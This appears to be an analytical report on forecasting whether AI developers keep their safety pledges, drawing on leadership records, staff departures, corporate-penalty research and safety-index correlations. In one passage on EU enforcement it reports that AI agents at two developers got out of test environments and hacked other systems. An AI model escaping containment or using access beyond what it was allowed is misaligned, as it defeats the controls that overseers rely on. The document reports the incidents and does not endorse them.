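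The evidence about **Sam Altman** mostly concerns his candour. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety. It found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Altman said he could have handled a dispute with one director "with more grace and care".

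That December, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first company, had twice urged its board to dismiss him for deceptive and chaotic behaviour. The board kept him. Two similar complaints more than a decade apart are more informative than one, but the first became news only because the second led journalists to look into his past, and they examine few chief executives' early careers that closely.

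In another case, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision and had never used it, and the company dropped it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and had his signature on them. He may have signed without reading closely. Either way, while the provision was in force, outsiders were less likely to hear about broken safety promises.

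Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. Dario Amodei, who had been its vice-president of research, has said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that he preferred to pursue his own with people he trusted. Leaving showed that the founders would give up senior jobs over a disagreement, but they also gained control of a new company, so it is weaker evidence that they put safety first than many people think. Their conduct since then is better evidence. They refused the Pentagon's terms even though this harmed the company, and they withdrew their pause commitment when they judged its drawbacks too great.

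**Google** is the only signatory of the September 2026 accord with both a long consumer record and a change of leader. Its privacy settlements with the FTC covered conduct under three chief executives: Eric Schmidt (Buzz), Larry Page (Safari) and Sundar Pichai (YouTube). The conduct therefore seems to reflect the company more than any one leader, although advertising funded the business throughout. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats for a lawsuit by Epic Games. The evidence included a message in which Pichai himself asked to turn off a chat's history. Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve evidence. Missing messages would seriously hinder the auditors who are supposed to check its AI controls.

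AI companies have retreated from promises under the same leaders who made them, so changes in leadership cannot explain the retreats. Pichai announced Google's ban on weapons work in 2018 and was still in charge when the company deleted it in 2025. Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg likewise led their companies both when they set limits on military use and when they retreated from them. All four developers that weakened their pause commitments also did so under the leaders who had made them. In each case, a forecaster who expected the pledge to last as long as its maker stayed in charge would have been wrong.

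### When safety staff leave

Senior executives sign pledges, but safety staff do much of the work of keeping them. When safety staff leave, their departures can be a cause of weaker adherence, a result of it, or neither.

Research on other industries suggests that many people leave because of misconduct. DesJardine and Briscoe studied 735 large US companies and found that more employees at every level left after regulators penalised their employer, often for competitors with cleaner records, according to Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds*. The effect was modest. A very large penalty, worth 5 percent of annual revenue, increased turnover by about 4 percent. People with inside knowledge can leave before outsiders learn of the misconduct. *Jumping Ship*, by Holzman, Kim and Miller, found that chief executives were more likely to leave in the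 months before the public learned of an SEC investigation.

| Departure | What had already happened | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Their team reportedly received much less computing power than OpenAI had promised | OpenAI dissolved the team, and in April 2025 loosened its safety framework |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic had loosened its rules for intelligence agencies | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment about two weeks later |
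| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment | Anthropic signed the White House accord |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, by early October 2026 | OpenAI had weakened its pause commitment and signed the accord | The accord's first deadlines fall on 31 December |

Leike's departure fits the pattern of leaving after a breach but before outsiders knew of it, since his complaint about computing power drew attention to the shortage. It also came before OpenAI loosened its framework. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Sharma, who led research on safeguards, left in the same week as staff at OpenAI. Sharma wrote in general terms about how hard it was to let values govern actions. The timing suggests he may have known what was coming, but he did not say so.

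Coxon and Robinson were more direct. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, but he judged current models low-risk and stayed. So fear of the technology doesn't distinguish those who leave from those who stay. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson's complaint deserves more weight in a forecast than a general warning because he could compare the reports with what the company did.

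The share of a team that resigns is more useful to know than the number. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Losing nearly half the team could slow the testing that a pledge requires, whatever people's reasons for leaving. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. Some of those who left, including Leike, joined Anthropic, so OpenAI's loss strengthened safety work there. Others left for reasons other than a broken promise. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024 largely to publish more freely.

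### Whether unusual structures have bound leaders

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted legal structures meant to stop profit from overriding their missions. If these work, a leader's personal record should matter less.

OpenAI's governance had its hardest test in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had the legal power to dismiss Altman without asking investors. The board dismissed him but had to take him back, because employees could leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. That outcome may deter later directors from dismissing him.

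In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the arrangement the attorneys general accepted that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 percent of the company and could appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. But when the arrangement began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

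Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five members with no financial stake in the company and a growing power to choose its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would eventually elect a majority of the board. When Pasricha described the arrangement in *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*, the trust controlled only one seat in five. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority on 14 April 2026.

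That was seven weeks after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The company's policy already required the board to consult the trust before changing the rules, so the trustees either agreed with the change or could not prevent it. This does not prove that the trust is powerless, since trustees who care about safety might have accepted Anthropic's reasons. But nobody outside the company can point to a decision in which the trust clearly overruled the founders.

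The trust's power may also be less secure than it looks. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has not published enough detail to be sure. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, August 2026) reported that the company was preparing shares with extra votes for Amodei and his co-founders. These would help the founders resist investors who wanted to cut spending on safety. Depending on the terms, they could also give the founders a larger say in any vote to change the trust, which would make a forecast for Anthropic depend even more on the founders' judgement.

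The independent board committees required by the White House accord have a similar weakness. Their members can ask awkward questions, but their seats depend on whoever elects them. At Meta, that person is Zuckerberg, who can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

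## What enforcement and reputation do to later conduct

Where a board cannot restrain a company's leaders, regulators, customers and investors sometimes can. A past penalty could lead a forecaster to either raise or lower the estimated risk of another offence. If a regulator fined a company heavily in 2019, the fine shows that the company broke the rules, which suggests habits that may continue, but it also gave managers a reason to change those habits.

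The cleanest test of whether fines work would be to fine some offenders at random and let the others go. Regulators instead tend to save heavy penalties for serious offenders, which can hide the effect of a fine. Suppose that without fines, 60 percent of serious offenders and 40 percent of minor ones would reoffend, and that a fine cuts the risk by a third. If the regulator fines only the serious offenders, 40 percent of each group will reoffend. A researcher comparing the two groups would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that fines don't work.

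### Price-fixers and polluters

Simpson and Koper (1992) studied reoffending among 38 companies that had faced at least one serious antitrust charge between 1928 and 1981. They used event history analysis to estimate how the chance of a new offence changed over time, controlling for the condition of the company, its industry and the economy. Companies seemed to reoffend less after a guilty verdict, and after antitrust crimes became felonies instead of misdemeanours. Neither result was robust, and a sample of 38 companies is too small to confirm them. Industry characteristics affected reoffending much more than the risk or severity of punishment did.

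In England, a fine apparently did not predict whether a polluter would offend again. Hunter (2023), in *Pinpointing persistent polluters*, analysed companies that the Environment Agency pursued between 2000 and 2016. Utilities, large companies and new companies were more likely to reoffend, but companies fined after their first offence were neither more nor less likely to do so. This is weak evidence that fines fail to deter, because the agency may have fined the companies that were most likely to reoffend. The finding is more useful to a forecaster, who only needs to know whether a fine helps predict reoffending.

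Hunter (2025), in *Testing the assumptions of history-dependent approaches to regulation*, used data from 2010 to 2021 to compare 445 companies that had broken environmental rules once and 1,826 that had done so repeatedly with 4,500 that had no recorded violations. Repeat violators made up 80 percent of all violators, although detection bias may have raised that figure. Several signs of financial difficulty, such as low income and high short-term debts, were associated with both single and repeated violations. Utilities were more likely to be repeat violators. One likely reason is that a water company treats sewage at many sites every day, which gives it many chances to break the rules. Similarly, an AI developer that releases a new model every few weeks has more chances to break a testing promise than one that releases a model once a year.

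### Repairing only what the inspector found

Workplace safety records are detailed enough to show whether companies cited for one violation also fix other faults. *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety* (Fan, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) tracked 2,965 listed US manufacturers from 2000 to 2014. Inspectors from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recorded 4,474 violations at 694 of them. The researchers compared each company's past violations with its violations per employee in the following year. They counted repeat violations of the same clause of the rules separately from violations of other clauses.

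Each additional past violation was associated with 7 percent fewer repeat violations but 3 percent more violations of other clauses. Repeats made up only about 3 percent of all violations, so total violations were still 2 percent higher. Fan and colleagues conclude that companies make quick repairs to satisfy the inspector without improving safety more widely.

Another explanation is that some companies are less safe than others. Fan and colleagues' main analysis allowed for differences between industries, states and years, but not for every lasting difference between companies. They got similar results from a further test designed to deal with unmeasured differences, but that test relies on assumptions that are hard to verify. The count of repeat violations is also incomplete, because OSHA labeled a violation a repeat only if the company had broken the same clause within the previous three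 years.

Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, followed individual plants for longer. They started with 23,499 inspections between 1992 and 2002 that had found a serious breach of at least one of 91 common standards, then checked every later inspection of the same plant for ten years. For the median standard, inspectors found another breach in 4 percent of later inspections. But many of those inspections covered just one complaint or were done by someone trained in a different kind of hazard. In planned inspections by a specialist in the relevant hazard, the figure was 7.6 percent.

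Some standards had much higher rates. Inspectors found new breaches of the general rule on guarding machines in 36 percent of planned safety inspections, partly because the rule is broad and the second breach could involve a different machine. For limits on dust, the figure was 31 percent. In some types of inspection, the rates rose a little in the first few years and then stayed fairly stable, so plants did not steadily slip back as time passed after the citation.

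These results suggest that a penalty should mainly change the forecast of whether a company will repeat the penalised fault. If a regulator penalises an AI developer for leaving a test environment connected to the internet, the developer will probably check its connections before the next test. The penalty is a much weaker reason to expect the developer's risk reports to become more candid.

Larger fines may lead to broader improvements. The average fine in the study by Fan and colleagues was about $1,700 per violation. They estimate that with fines above $10,828 per violation, past violations would be associated with fewer later ones instead of more. Few fines were that large, so the exact threshold is doubtful. Mendeloff and colleagues found a similar pattern in three of the six types of inspection they examined. Inspectors were 24 to 80 percent less likely to find a new breach of the original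 standard at plants whose fines for other violations totaled more than about $20,000 than at plants with the smallest fines.

In planned and complaint-based safety inspections, by contrast, new breaches were 20 to 30 percent more common where the fine for the original breach had been large. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect that this reflects how inspectors search more than how plants behave. Inspectors read a plant's file before they visit and probably look hardest for the hazards that drew large fines before.

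Voluntary certification also seemed to help. Among manufacturers certified under OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety, those with more past violations tended to have fewer later ones. This finding is more encouraging than the research on outside certification in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. But the manufacturers chose to be certified, so they may already have been more willing to learn from mistakes.

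*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), a review of research on deterring corporate crime, favours combining several measures over relying on one. It compares this approach to strategies against gang violence.

### Guilty pleas and deferred prosecution

US prosecutors can settle a criminal case against a company in two main ways. The company can plead guilty and be convicted, or prosecutors can agree to defer or drop the charges if the company pays a penalty and meets conditions for a few years. The conditions often include a new compliance programme, and sometimes an independent monitor who reports to the government. Critics say these agreements let large companies buy their way out of a conviction.

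Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, collected 127 such agreements and 85 guilty pleas by listed US companies between 2001 and 2018. JPMorgan settled four times, and 22 companies in total, about 12 percent, settled more than once. That percentage is a rough base rate for being caught and prosecuted again within the period. The true rate of reoffending must be higher, because some crimes are never discovered and others were still under investigation when the data ended.

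Shirley then estimated how the probability of different kinds of misconduct in a given year changed after a company's first settlement. The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large between the two kinds of settlement if both kinds had the same effect. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

| Later misconduct | Original crimes included | Change after deferred prosecution | Change after guilty plea | Probability of such a gap by chance |
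|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that led to prosecution | All | −14 points | +2 points | 0.04 |
| Crime that led to prosecution | Financial only | −18 points | −21 points | 0.89 |
| Accounting misconduct punished by the SEC | All | −8 points | 0 points | 0.12 |
| Accounting misconduct punished by the SEC | Financial only | −10 points | +8 points | Below 0.01 |
| Violation of other regulations | All | +7 points | 0 points | 0.12 |
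| Violation of other regulations | Financial only | +9 points | +15 points | 0.31 |

The deferred prosecutions and guilty pleas in the first row involve different mixes of crimes, which may explain why deferred prosecution appears to do better. Prosecutors used it for 84 percent of financial crimes, while 30 of the 34 environmental cases ended in guilty pleas. Among financial crimes alone, the advantage disappears, but only 18 of those cases were guilty pleas, so the estimate for them is very imprecise. The figures also do not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that companies with deferred prosecutions were more likely to violate other regulations than companies that pleaded guilty. Among financial crimes, that difference is reversed.

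Part of the fall in prosecuted crime also comes from how the sample was chosen. It includes only companies that had allegedly committed a crime before their first settlement, so the earlier years were certain to contain alleged crimes. Shirley describes the results as associations rather than effects of the settlements, because prosecutors do not publish their reasons for choosing one kind of settlement over the other.

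No single condition of the agreements made a measurable difference, including the 36 requirements to hire an independent monitor. Shirley cites research by Gallo and colleagues, who found that companies committed fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was present, but that violations increased after the monitor left. A forecaster therefore needs to know when supervision ends, because good conduct under a monitor is much weaker evidence about a company's conduct once the monitor has left.

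### When a bad name costs more than the fine

Companies that escape a large fine may still lose customers, investors or staff. Economists estimate this loss by measuring how much a company's market value falls when news of misconduct breaks, then subtracting the fines, damages and clean-up costs. If shareholders lose $100 million and these costs come to $30 million, investors expect the damaged reputation to cost the company roughly $70 million in future business.

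For pollution, the reputational loss appears to be close to zero. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but that the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties. According to the investment firm Mirova's summary of the same title, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with data on fines for 148 of them. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent over two days when the press first reported an allegation. The cases came from a single newspaper, so they were probably more newsworthy than most violations.

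*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. It also found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases. Average fines in those cases were larger in dollars than before but smaller relative to the companies' market value, and share prices fell less.

By contrast, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) estimated in *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* that the reputational loss from false accounts was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. This is probably because the victims of false accounts do business with the company. Investors who can no longer trust its figures demand better terms or take their money elsewhere, and suppliers may do the same. People who live next to a polluting factory often buy nothing from it, so they have no business to withdraw.

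Concern for its reputation restrains a company most when the people it harms are also people it needs, and when they can find out about the harm and go elsewhere. This gives AI companies more reason to keep some promises than others. A bank that learns an AI developer has exposed its data can move to a competitor, so the developer has a commercial reason to keep its promises about customers' data. But the victims of an attack planned with a model's help may never have been the developer's customers. A large attack would probably also frighten customers and lead to new laws, but a skipped test that happens to cause no harm might have no consequences for the company. Similarly, the share prices of companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets did not fall on average.

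These studies measure what investors expect misconduct to cost, not whether the company behaves better afterwards. Managers who own a lot of shares have reason to care about a large fall in the price, but they could respond by hiding the next problem more carefully.

### When good works precede bad ones

Companies with good reputations sometimes behave worse later. One possible reason is what psychologists call moral licensing, where people who have done something good may then feel entitled to do something less good. In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) tested this idea on 49 Fortune 500 companies. They predicted that after a company acted in socially responsible ways, its leaders would feel they had earned moral credit and would later treat employees, customers or others badly.

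The companies that had behaved more responsibly in the past were more likely to act irresponsibly later. According to Nealon's account for the University of California, this tendency was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image. The important trait was therefore how leaders presented themselves in public, which is easy to confuse with how much they privately cared about behaving well.

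The study covers only 49 companies and cannot measure what their executives were thinking. Large, prominent companies may also run more charitable programmes and attract more reports of misconduct, without one causing the other. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a research review, gives Volkswagen and Enron as examples. Volkswagen had publicised its efforts to make its cars greener before its emissions scandal, and Enron's former chief executive Kenneth Lay was a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed. Both cases were chosen because they ended in scandal, so they can't show how many companies did good works and then continued to behave well.

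A company can also do good to make up for earlier harm. *The Conditional Effect of CEO Organizational Identification on the CSR-CSIR Interrelationship*, a conference paper, calls this moral cleansing. Meta agreed to its child safety settlement in August 2026, and the following month Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which he had reportedly drafted. This may have been moral cleansing, but Meta may also have been trying to avoid stricter rules, and five other companies signed the same text.

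Managers are most likely to treat a good reputation as permission to behave badly when they think they have earned some leeway and expect nobody important to object. This is harder to do when customers check a company's conduct and can leave. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, which is a reason to examine it as closely as AI companies with worse reputations. But a study of 49 companies in other industries is far too little evidence to predict that Anthropic will behave worse than those AI companies.

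### The penalties AI companies face in December 2026

When AI companies made their pledges in 2023 and 2024, a company that broke one risked mainly bad publicity, unless its public statements were deceptive enough to bring a consumer protection case. Laws with penalties now cover some of the promised conduct.

| Rules | Who can enforce them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
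| California's Senate Bill 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody | None |

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). By mid-October, it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations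 of both, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law, and it would happen partly because they had been open about the incidents.

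California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. New York sets a higher penalty for later violations, so a company's record will directly affect how much it is fined for another offence. The state penalties are still small for the largest developers, since a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The maximum European fine for that company would be much larger, at $1.5 billion.

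Even a fine of that size might not deter a company that thought it was unlikely to be caught. If its managers saw a 10 percent chance of the full fine, the expected cost would be $150 million, or less than 4 percent of one month's revenue. Skipping a test could be worth more than that if it let the company launch before a competitor. Losing access to the European market would cost much more, so the Commission's power to restrict sales may matter more than its power to fine.

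The accord adds no penalty. A company that never hired the promised auditor would face only embarrassment and perhaps White House disapproval. If it falsely claimed publicly to have hired one, regulators might be able to treat the statement as deceptive, much as the Federal Trade Commission treated broken privacy promises.

### When an old record should count for less

A company's record is less useful for predicting its conduct once a new law covers that conduct, someone checks compliance, and the company would lose more than it gained by breaking the law. Suppose companies with good records used to keep a certain voluntary promise 80 percent of the time, and companies with bad records 60 percent. If a well-enforced law raised these figures to 97 and 94 percent, companies with good records would still be more likely to comply, but the difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to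 3.

Safety frameworks are the best current example of how a legal requirement can make past conduct less predictive. Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published one, which was a good reason at the time to doubt similar promises. It is much weaker evidence of whether a company will publish one in 2027 if California's law requires it to, because anyone can see whether the document exists and the attorney general can act if it doesn't.

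A law should change the forecast less if compliance is hard to check. Facebook, Google and Twitter were under binding privacy orders when they allegedly broke their promises again, and the required audits do not seem to have exposed them. It is similarly hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has properly run every test in its framework. Until regulators have inspected several companies and acted on what they found, a forecaster should give a company's old record on testing only slightly less weight because of the law.

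A company's record should still count fully where the law has not changed. None of these laws requires a company to restore a pause commitment it has dropped, and the accord's promises about auditors and board committees remain voluntary. Manufacturers also seem to have responded narrowly to safety citations, so a penalty for one kind of misconduct is a poor reason to ignore a company's record on another.

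The new laws may also lead companies to amend their promises instead of openly breaking them. California lets a developer amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company can avoid a penalty by changing an inconvenient commitment before breaking it. Similarly, companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure dropped their emissions targets more often than companies elsewhere. Forecasters should expect fewer open breaches and more amendments, and give more weight to how often a company has rewritten its promises than to how often it has been caught breaking them.

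## Testing the record against AI conduct and making a forecast

If companies carry their habits from one field or year to the next, those that score well on one measure should tend to score well on another. Three pairs of published scores allow a rough test. Each test uses rank correlation, which ignores how far apart the companies' scores are. The usual formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result, ρ, ranges from −1 if the two rankings are in opposite order to 1 if they are identical.

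With so few companies, a high correlation can easily be luck. Researchers can check by listing every possible order of the companies and counting how many match at least as well as the real one. By convention, they take a result seriously if fewer than 5 percent of the orders do.

### The safety index in 2025 and 2026

Seven companies appear in both the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices. The ranks below leave out Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which were not in the summer 2025 edition.

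| Company | 2025 score | 2026 score | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/336, or 0.89. Only 31 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven companies (0.6 percent) would match the 2025 order this well or better, so luck is a poor explanation for the match.

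Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the top three and the rest. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and the same three companies led a year later. Among the other four, the correlation is only 0.4, and xAI and Meta switched order between the two years.

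Some features of the index would make the order look stable even if conduct had changed. Four of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also graded companies in 2025, and a reviewer who thought poorly of a company the first time may have been slower to notice an improvement. Many of the indicators were also the same. A company often had the same safety team, framework and chief executive in June 2026 as in June 2025, so this comparison is a much easier test than predicting AI conduct from a privacy case in 2011.

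### The 2023 promises and the 2026 index

The second comparison uses scores from two research teams, with a longer gap between them. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 White House pledges using documents published by the end of 2024, while the 2026 index used evidence up to June 2026. Only four companies have both scores.

| Company | White House score | White House rank | 2026 index rank | d² |
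|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 76.7% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. This is close to 0.89, but four companies can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 4 of those (17 percent) would match at least this well. Only a perfect match could have passed the 5 percent test. The match would have been perfect if two of the disputed yes-or-no judgements behind the White House scores had gone the other way.

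Both comparisons test whether companies that do well on one measure of AI safety also do well on another, and they seem to. Neither comparison involves an earlier technology. In both, companies also get credit for publishing, whether or not they are better at keeping promises. The two results share the 2026 grades, so they don't confirm the pattern independently.

### Digital rights scores and the 2023 promises

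Only the third comparison tests whether conduct on an earlier technology correlates with conduct on AI. Five of the companies that Ranking Digital Rights scores also have a White House score.

| Company | Digital rights, total | Digital rights, privacy only | White House score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 52% | 73.3% |
| Google | 49% | 49% | 76.7% |
| Meta | 47% | 46% | 66.7% |
| Apple | 44% | 55% | 13.3% |
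| Amazon | 27% | In the lowest two of 14 | 66.7% |

Amazon and Meta tie on the White House score, so each is ranked 3.5, the average of third and fourth place. The short formula is slightly inaccurate when there are ties, so the correlations below come from applying the ordinary correlation formula to the ranks.

| Digital rights score used | With Apple | Without Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.72 | 0.74 |
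| Privacy only | −0.15 | 0.74 |

Companies with higher total scores for respecting users' rights also did better on their AI pledges, and including or excluding Apple makes little difference. On privacy alone, the relationship depends entirely on Apple, which had the best privacy score and by far the worst score on the White House pledges. Apple signed those pledges late, which is a reason to leave it out. But a forecaster in 2024 would have had no grounds for excluding the company with the best reputation for privacy.

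None of the four correlations is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With five companies, a correlation would have to be about 0.9 to reach that level, and 10 of the 120 possible orders (8 percent) would match the total scores as well as the real order does. With four companies, only a perfect match would be significant, and the tie between Amazon and Meta rules that out. A researcher who chose the version after seeing the results could report either a strong relationship or none.

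The comparison also can't show that conduct in one period predicts conduct in the next, because the digital rights scores cover policies in force in August 2024 and the White House scores cover documents up to December 2024. Ranking Digital Rights, like the other two teams, looks mainly at what companies publish, so a company with a large policy department would do well on both sets of scores.

Penalties for breaking privacy orders are a more objective measure of conduct, and using them leads to a different result. Google and Meta, which had both paid such penalties by 2022, have White House scores that average 72 percent. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, which had not, average 51 percent, or 70 percent without Apple. Among these five companies, those that had paid penalties did not do worse on the AI pledges. Five companies are too few to show that the record is irrelevant, but this comparison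 does not support the usual inference that worse past conduct predicts worse conduct on AI.

### The order held while the promises weakened

Six of the seven companies in the first comparison scored higher in 2026 than in 2025. Four of the six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause by then, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, so some of this weakening came before the 2025 edition of the index. Scores could still rise because the index covers dozens of practices, and better tests or fuller reports can outweigh a weaker pledge.

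The order of the companies was almost perfectly stable, but it did not help predict which of the four leaders would keep its promise to stop, because none of them kept it intact. For anyone relying on a pause commitment, this is the main limit of all three comparisons.

A high rank also did not mean that a company would keep its narrower practices. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first, partly because it did not train on user data. The next month, Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats. Zhipu ranked near the bottom, and in 2025 the institute urged it to publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. A year later Zhipu still had not, so in that case the best predictor was that the pledge was already unfulfilled in 2025.

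When four companies all weaken their pledges, each may have been likely to do so anyway, or something may have pushed them all at once. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of weakening its pledge, the chance that all four would do so is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent, but it rises to 66 percent if each had a 90 percent chance. We can't tell from the outcome alone whether each company's risk was high or they shared a cause. But all four pointed to their competitors, which suggests a shared cause.

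The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three positions depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none of the three companies offered to stop first. A forecast of whether any one of them will pause therefore depends mostly on whether the others will agree to do the same.

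### Writing a question about the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 can be used to make a forecast before the outcome is known. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact. The first step is to turn part of the accord into a question that two people with opposite views of a company would answer the same way.

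*Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, began as an attempt to write a forecasting question about whether AI companies would renege on their safety frameworks. Much of the frameworks' language was too vague for this. Google DeepMind's framework described measures that "may" be applied. Anthropic promised security that would make theft of its model weights "unlikely" for attackers not backed by a state, but didn't give a probability or say who would judge it.

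The post counts something as a commitment only if it follows words such as "will", "shall" or "commit to" and is a condition for continuing development, deployment or key security. A company reneges if it formally retracts or weakens the commitment, or if credible evidence shows that the company failed to carry it out. The post also uses the reading of the text most lenient to the company.

Under that definition, Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment would probably count as reneging, but the four-way coding used for AI pledges separates rewritten promises from broken ones. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about Anthropic and still be 90 percentage points apart if only one of them counted a rewritten promise as broken.

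Some of the deadlines that the White House published in December are precise enough for a forecasting question. For example, each company agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A question about whether a company publishes its audit would be easy to settle, but it would not measure whether the company kept its promise. The audit clause, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, does not mention publishing the auditor's assessments, so a company could comply without showing them to anyone outside the company.

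Hiring the auditor is a better subject. For Meta, the question could be: "Will public evidence available by 31 January 2027 show that Meta had hired a named external auditor under the accord by 31 December 2026?" The rules need to cover the likely disputes in advance:

- The answer is yes if Meta, the auditor or the government names the firm and confirms that the agreement was in place by the deadline.
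- The firm's task must include checking the controls on Meta's models. The accountants who audit Meta's finances do not count unless they take on this work too.
- An organisation that already tests Meta's models counts if it agrees to check these controls, because the September text allows an "auditor or evaluator".
- The firm and its key staff may not own shares in Meta. The LessWrong post also rules out financial transactions with the company, but that would exclude every auditor that Meta pays.
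- The answer is no if Meta hires nobody, hires late, uses its own staff or refuses to name the firm.

The last rule counts broken, rewritten and unverifiable promises as "no". That is acceptable for a yes-or-no forecast as long as the scorer also records which of the three applies.

### Choosing a base rate and updating it

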